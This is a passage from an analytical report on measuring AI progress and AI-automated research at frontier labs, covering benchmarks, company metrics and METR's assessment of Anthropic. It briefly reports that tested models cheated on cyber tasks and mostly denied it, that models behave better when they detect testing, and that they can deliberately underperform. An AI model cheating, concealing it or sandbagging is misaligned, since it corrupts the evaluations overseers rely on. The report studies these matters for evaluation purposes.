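The main example is Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities Anthropic considered so dangerous that it started an initiative costing over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a better argument against Mythos being unique than against it being a large advance. AISI tested both models and counted them among the largest jumps it had seen.

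A rising number of discoveries is much weaker evidence of greater AI capability than one remarkable discovery, since people may be trying more often. AISI estimated that a long cyber-range run cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run costs about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If a cheap model has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, it has a 51% chance of finding it in 71 independent attempts. The number of incidents also rises with use. Counts can fall while capability rises if companies fix problems quietly or attackers avoid detection.

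### Which way the errors point

Errors can make models look better or worse than they are. A constant error shifts the measured level of capability but does not change the measured rate of progress. An error can create a false acceleration or hide a real one only if it changes over time.

| Source of error | Measured level | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | Too high | Too high if the practice is spreading |
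| Test questions in the training data (contamination) | Too high | Too high if leaks are increasing |
| Cheating during tests | Too high | Too high if newer models cheat more successfully |
| Weak elicitation (poor prompts, tools or token limits) | Too low | Too low if newer models would gain more from better ones |
| Tests that are too easy | Too low | Too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Too low if newer models do it more |
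| Delay before release | Too low | Depends on whether the delay is growing |

Private tests are the usual remedy for the first two problems. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. A lower score on a private test doesn't prove contamination, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, and 44% on PortBench. The American GPT-5.4 mini had a similar gap, scoring 73% and 41%. Either both models had an unfair advantage on the public test or PortBench is harder.

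Cheating has become a more serious problem as models have become more resourceful. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Testers who don't read through what a model did may count a task as solved when the model cheated.

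Models score lower, sometimes much lower, when testers don't draw out their full abilities. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%. Scores also depend on the "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and breaks up its work. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on one coding benchmark by almost 40%. If a tester upgrades the scaffold between two models, some of the measured progress will come from the scaffold. AISI avoids this by keeping its setup fixed, but recent models benefit most from larger token limits, so a fixed limit makes progress look slower than it is. AISI also says it probably slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, which would make the true Chinese lag a little shorter than estimated.

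Models may also detect that they are being tested. METR says they typically do, and that they then behave better. This mostly distorts tests of a model's inclinations, such as whether it tends to break rules, and makes the model look safer than it is. A model could also hide its abilities. In its trends report, AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. METR now uses automated monitors to look for deliberate underperformance.

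### The gap between internal use and release

Even a perfect test of a released model shows only what its developer could build in the past. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5, in June. Between those dates, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed a cyber range no model had completed before. Models can therefore improve noticeably without a public release.

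If the delay between internal use and release stays constant, outsiders see the right rate of progress, only late. If the delay grows, they see too low a rate:

released rate = internal rate × (1 − months of delay added per month)

In this invented example, a developer's best internal model gains 14 index points in the first year and 20 in the second.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
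| Best internal model | 150 | 164 | 184 |
| Best released model | 146.5 | 160.5 | 174.5 |
| Delay | 3 months | 3 months | 5.7 months |

Progress inside the company has accelerated by a factor of 1.4, but the released models gain 14 points in both years. The only outward sign is that each model arrives a few weeks later than it otherwise would. A developer might have good reasons for the delay, such as safety testing or a shortage of chips to serve customers. It could also release a smaller, cheaper model and keep the best one for its own researchers.

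Todd's figures for Mythos Preview show how much the choice of tests and dates can affect estimates of progress. Outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, which may explain the difference. If the model were dated by a full release a month later, the same progress would have taken three months, and the apparent speed-up would fall from threefold to twofold.

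Shortening the delay between a model's first internal use and its release can also make steady progress appear to accelerate. If a developer making a steady 14 points a year cut that delay from six months to three over a year, its released models would gain 17.5 points, because they would reflect 15 months of progress. To rule this out, an analyst needs to know when staff first used each model, and companies rarely publish that date.

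## What do AI companies' own figures say about AI doing AI research?

AI companies know far more than outsiders about how their researchers use new models, and during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of what they know. Toner and colleagues describe the evidence on AI research automation as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Those releases have since become much fuller. They leave little doubt that AI does a large share of the work at both companies, but they don't reliably show how much faster the research is going.

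### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation and its effects, which they sort into four types by how a company would collect the data.

| Type | Where the data comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests of AI systems | Scores on research tasks; how often monitoring catches an AI that testers told to sabotage an experiment |
| Survey | Questions to staff | Self-reported speed-up; AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run |
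| Operational | Records of everyday work | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-generated work |
| Organisational | Accounts and internal rules | How the company divides its compute; capital share of spending; what AI may do without approval |

The capital share is probably the easiest to produce, because finance departments already have the numbers:

capital share = compute costs of research and development / total research and development spending

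As AI takes over work from people, spending on compute should rise relative to spending on wages. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If its compute spending rises to $18 billion and its other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90%. But the extra $10 billion could have paid for AI agents that do research or for one enormous training run, and only the agents would count as automation. The capital share is therefore much more useful with a breakdown of how the compute was used.

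To measure how researchers use their time, a company would install software that monitors their screens and sorts their activity into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI agent or checking its output. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking it would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may not like being watched.

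One of the oversight metrics tracks defects. The company samples AI-generated code, analyses and logs, and records whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had and how long they took to find. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, AI's work needs more checking than it gets. Bugs in code are fairly easy to define, but a misread experiment may not be noticed until much later, and researchers may disagree about whether it was misread.

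Chan and colleagues also warn that none of these metrics necessarily tracks progress. AI could do nearly every research task while one task still done by humans, such as setting the research direction, slowed the rest. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### Code written by Claude

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic gets the figure by tracing merged lines back to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not traced to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

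Lines of code merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. An agent can write 500 lines for a job that a careful engineer might do in 50.

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in an October securities filing, put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If the June paper and the filing count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Research is very unlikely to have sped up nearly that much, so the filing's figure mostly shows that lines of code are no longer a useful measure of productivity.

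Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of labour.

### How much of the research Claude leads

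Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the share of the company's research and development led by Claude, including work other than coding, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic weights each task by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

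The word "led" is easy to misread. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains it as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research. The Rundown AI gives a far more modest definition, in which Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. An agent that repairs a broken data pipeline and then asks an engineer whether to install the fix could meet this definition. The 26% figure therefore does not mean that Claude sets a quarter of Anthropic's research agenda.

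The June paper also uses Claude to grade Claude, counting a Claude Code session as successful if a Claude judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A judge that shares the agent's blind spots may pass wrong work that looks right. A constant bias would not make the success rate rise, but the rate could rise if newer models have become better at writing convincing mistakes.

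Anthropic tested research judgement using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in five (an invented figure), a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would have the better idea 29% of the time, which would make it worth consulting but not reliable enough to make the decisions itself.

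The better evidence comes from tasks with a score that no judge can influence. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, then measures how much faster Claude can make it run. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was and does not carry over to real training. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

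### OpenAI's inputs, process and outputs

OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration* in 2026, the first on 6 September and the second on 18 November. The November report covers inputs (such as agent use and researchers' time), process (such as researchers' own views of AI) and outputs (code, experiments and scores on a capability index). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises many of its figures. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the report's charts of code and experiments.

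| Measure | Change | How OpenAI produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher, per day | $600 in mid-August, $2,400 in October | Usage valued at list prices |
| Agent runtime per researcher, per day | Elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays | Usage records |
| Code per contributor | About eightfold | Count of lines changed |
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks without human help | 23% in March, 46% in October | Estimates of outcomes and of human working time |
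| Success on 4–8 hour tasks without human help | 13% in March, 35% in October | The same |
| Experiments per researcher | Recently almost flat | Count |

Measures of agent activity have grown much faster than anything close to a research result. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use in dollars, and that trend would mean a 4,096-fold rise if it lasted a year. The dollar figures rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work, and they are based on list prices rather than what the computing costs OpenAI. Token counts are no better. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, though the amount of legal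 work done presumably did not grow that much.

Grendel1209 reads the flat experiment count as evidence against a large speed-up. But the count may be flat because compute is short, since an agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes and then wait days for chips. Researchers could also be running better experiments rather than more of them. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its compute had also grown a lot.

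For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures and cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. If researchers learned to delegate only the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. The rate already varies by task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

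These rates suggest that OpenAI's agents work less independently than one of the company's announcements, read on its own, would imply. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were completing only about a third of 4–8 hour tasks without help. That doesn't contradict the announcement, because people supervise interns.

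Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that such data discredits forecasts based on benchmarks. A projection from benchmark scores put the best models' 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Part of the difference may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as requested, though real work is also messier than a benchmark. If a quarter of requests are impossible, an agent that completes all the others will succeed 75% of the time and never reach an 80% horizon of any length. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to distrust the 26.7-hour projection, but they are weak evidence of the models' true ability.

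OpenAI's less quantitative evidence may be more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. This is evidence of behaviour rather than opinion, and nobody had much reason to inflate it. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained of "AI slop" and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pre-training of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A few interviews can't establish how much those insights mattered, but the help was with ideas, the area where both companies had previously described AI as weakest.

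Two further kinds of data don't rely on ratings by staff or AI. One is how a company divides its compute, which Anthropic included among its September measures, calling compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Such data can reveal changes that satellite images miss. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up most of those chips, so the total hardly changed, and satellite images of the data centres would not have shown this shift.

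The other figure is pre-training loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These curves show whether pre-training is improving faster, but they don't cover gains from reinforcement learning and can't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

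### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

The company's other figures are also a reason for caution. By the formula in the section on researchers, a company whose AI does 26% of the work has 1.35 times the research effort of its staff alone. Claude led 26% of the work only in August, and in February it led under 1%. A fourfold gain in March would therefore have had to come almost entirely from tasks where Claude helped but did not lead. That is possible, since a good assistant can save a lot of time, but it would mean that the 26% index leaves out most of what AI contributes.

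OpenAI instead asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can produce as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). The two companies have different staff and tools, so their answers don't contradict each other, but the difference in wording alone could explain much of the gap between 1.7 and 4.

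The best-known reason to distrust such estimates is a trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how useful today's models are.

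In February 2026, METR reported problems with its attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Finding developers willing to work without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful, and some would no longer take part if they had to do half the work without it. Others held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the new results understate its benefit. METR estimated that AI saved 18% of the time for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

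Surveys can also understate how much AI helps. Chan and colleagues note that as people get used to their tools, they expect a larger benefit before they count it as a real boost. People may also stop reporting the time saved on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

A company that appears to be speeding up attracts investors, customers and recruits. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It then repeated the figure in *the work now within reach*, a piece about why customers would spend more on AI. OpenAI had also announced the target date for its research intern a year in advance, which gave it a reason to conclude that it had met the target.

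Safety rules, by contrast, give companies a reason to understate AI's role in their research. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if its impact is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A company that claims large gains from AI may therefore imply that it has crossed its own threshold. Chan and colleagues also expect that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their own reputations.

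Companies also withhold evidence from their rivals, whether or not it suggests that AI is speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that outside evaluators found most informative. Naam complains that Anthropic publishes less detailed data than OpenAI, even though Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

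Because of these opposing incentives, an analyst should give most weight to figures that undermine the claims a company would like to make. OpenAI gained nothing commercially by reporting a 25% success rate on code for running its own models, and Anthropic did not have to add the footnote showing that Claude's suggestions were worse than good human decisions four times out of five.

Securities filings deserve more trust than blog posts because American regulators and investors can sue a company over false or materially misleading statements, so Anthropic's lawyers will have wanted evidence for the 90% and the 45-fold increase. But the law does not require a company to choose the measure that best reflects the speed of its research, and an accurate count of lines can still mislead. Lawyers would also rather disclose a risk that never materialises than omit one that does, so legal caution may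 explain some of the urgency in Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

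## What did outside examiners find inside Anthropic?

On 5 November 2026, the same week as that filing, the outside evaluator METR published its conclusions after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence.

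### Eleven weeks of access

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

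The evaluators worked from records and conversations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither asked to try unreleased models nor were given the chance, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. They could check whether the company's numbers were consistent with each other and with what its researchers said, but they had to take the benchmark scores largely on trust. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

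METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Fast progress might please investors but would also bring Anthropic closer to its own safety threshold, so it is hard to say which way such pressures would push the estimate.

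### Anthropic's version of the index

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks. Todd thinks mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index at the top end, and would watch the AECI more closely because coding and agent skills matter more for a feedback loop. But a company may tune its models to its own benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this as a possible reason for Mythos Preview's high score.

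The AECI's great advantage is that it covers unreleased models. METR could date each one by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, so changes in the delay before release could not create a false acceleration or hide a real one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration factor to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic published with an earlier model.

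### Between 1.1 and 2.9

The factor of 1.9 compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent rate from METR's chart as 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. Some summaries used a different baseline. Chan and Huamani wrote that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as "a year earlier", and Cotra compared the past year with the twelve months before it. If progress was already speeding up during METR's 19-month baseline, either comparison would give a factor smaller than 1.9.

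| Estimate | Acceleration factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about the difficulty of tasks |
| All developers | 1.4 | Other companies' models as well as Anthropic's |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

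The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't cover the choice of models. The alternative analyses are more worrying. Any such index has to infer how much harder one task is than another, but few models can do the hardest tasks. The further apart those tasks are in difficulty, the more a model has improved when it solves many more of them. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

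A factor of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, so the published index data can't establish a doubling on their own. METR's overall judgement must therefore depend heavily on evidence that readers can't see. Even with that evidence, METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, and its team did not all agree.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. One is that the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which makes its recent progress look too impressive by comparison. In that case the true factor is closer to 1.4, and if the recent rate is 29 points a year, the earlier rate was about 21 rather than 15. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Adding the rivals' models would then distort the trend, and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic. Governments could test the second explanation by running older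 models from Anthropic and its rivals on private benchmarks. If it is right, the rivals' scores should fall further than Anthropic's.

### A jump or a faster pace

Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models that this single jump might explain much of the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute for that model, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. Extra compute could explain much of the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that five times the training compute is worth about 10 points on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic gained only about 14 points more over the year than it would have at its old rate. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks.

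METR saw the training compute figures and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found that newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

More compute is also unlikely to explain a lasting change. By the same conversion, 14 extra points correspond to about nine times the compute. If Anthropic's methods kept improving at their old pace, its training compute would have had to grow roughly 40-fold a year, instead of the usual four- to fivefold, to account for the change. Its spending on compute and infrastructure has grown only a little over fourfold a year since 2023. With better chips and a larger share of spending going to training, training compute could grow faster than total spending, but hardly fast enough to reach 40-fold a year.

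A mixture of the two explanations is harder to rule out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the pace after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier pace. Allowing ten weeks for researchers' use of Mythos to affect later models raised this to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. These are one forum user's fits to a few points with wide error bars, so they don't refute METR, but they show that the public data are compatible with a smaller speed-up.

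### How much of it was AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.8. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, an 80% share means AI adds just 0.24. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, and the acceleration factor it has to be combined with is also uncertain.

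METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement.

The rate of AI progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So a 1.9-fold speedup doesn't by itself show that AI is automating research. METR's baseline starts at almost the same time, so if Anthropic kept pace with the field, METR's doubling would come on top of the earlier one. But Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later speedup look bigger.

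Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of implementation work, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, people now test many more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way if there are enough chips to run the extra experiments. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured explanation is blacked out, except for a note that it is a "non-AI factor".

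In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster the best internal model made their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned the fourfold estimate Anthropic published from its March survey, because it was unclear what staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering. The emoji polls deserve at least as much suspicion. Still, a 12-fold gain in personal speed would be consistent with a doubling of progress, since experiments may have to wait for chips. Cotra argues that a doubling would require a gain of roughly that size.

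The acceleration METR described comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life" there.

### Bottlenecks

METR also looked for anything that might stop the pace from rising further. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Chan and Huamani give compute and data as examples of the limits METR had in mind. This finding doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because a company may not notice a shortage until it runs into it, and forecasts of a year's research are often wrong.

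Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't compare its position with that of OpenAI, where a shortage of compute may already be limiting agents. If Anthropic has avoided this problem, it would be useful to know how.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. It told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

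Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had described the general approach, in which the company gives evaluators information about compute and training that it considers too sensitive to publish, and they share their conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

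The hidden evidence probably doesn't contain decisive proof. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. Someone who read the full version would be better informed but still have to make a judgement.

Even with full access, METR's result would still apply only to "well-specified tasks", the kind that a program or a language model can grade. Much real work is messier. Naam calculates that, for the same models, the 80% time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. If so, twice the progress on benchmarks means less than twice the progress in useful ability. But saturation hides some of the newest models' gains, which makes benchmarks understate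 progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about automated research in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the dangers of its models, and Anthropic gave METR a more detailed private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Under Anthropic's scaling policy, a doubling is the first condition of the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

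Brinsa describes a private version that was much less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

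The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of two. An estimate of 1.97 with a realistic margin of error gives almost an even chance that the true value is above two. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough to make "not yet" a fair summary. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A minister who read only the public version could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was some way off.

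METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim, partly because its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not automate research in important fields. It asked for better surveys and more leading indicators. By August, Anthropic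 had at least one such indicator but kept its value private.

### Who was surprised

Well-informed readers reacted differently to the assessment. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, found little of it surprising, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was more surprised that others, including METR's own team, were surprised. The team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

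METR's staff had expected different things. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but other staff disagreed with this conclusion. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful as before. The estimate was also of researchers' output, which can double without doubling the pace of progress.

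Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. People who trusted the companies' statements changed their minds less than people who had waited for outside confirmation, so their reactions are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. METR's main contribution was that outsiders examined the internal data and reached a conclusion similar to Anthropic's.

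### Other companies

METR's factor of two applies only to Anthropic. The 1.4 figure comes from a trend that includes Anthropic's models, so it does not describe the company's rivals. If Anthropic gained partly by catching up after a slow period, the industry as a whole may have accelerated much less.

Scores for released models give a rough check. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Scores rose about 14 points a year both before and after Gemini 3 Pro, which gives an acceleration factor of about 1. But Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.4. The comparison also leaves out any unreleased models OpenAI and Google were using internally.

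Other developers have similar coding agents, and OpenAI's researchers use theirs heavily, so Anthropic is probably not the only company that has sped up. The speedup could still differ a lot between companies, because it depends on how much compute a company gives its agents, how good its best internal model is and whether its experiments have to wait for chips. A company that keeps its strongest model from most of its staff for security reasons might gain less from it than a rival with a slightly weaker model that everyone uses.

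## How can governments obtain inside knowledge, and how far can they trust it?

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic decided how much METR could publish. Governments often rely on companies' voluntary cooperation too, but they have powers that a nonprofit lacks.

| Route | What it can reach | How soon | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary briefings and tests | Models close to release, and whatever staff agree to explain | Days to weeks | The company chooses the subject and the timing |
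| Reporting duties | Facts that the law defines in advance | Hours to months, once the law exists | Companies can satisfy an outdated definition and reveal little |
| Subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce documents) | Existing records and sworn testimony | Months, or longer if the company goes to court | Investigators get only what they knew to ask for |
| Officials placed in companies | Daily work and unreleased models | Quickly, once they are in place | They see what their hosts show them and may come to share their hosts' views |
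| Whistleblowers | Things that managers want to hide | Unpredictable | One person sees part of the company and may have a grievance or a stake |
| Espionage | Foreign developers that won't answer questions | Years to get in, then quickly | Targets may exaggerate to their own bosses or plant false material |

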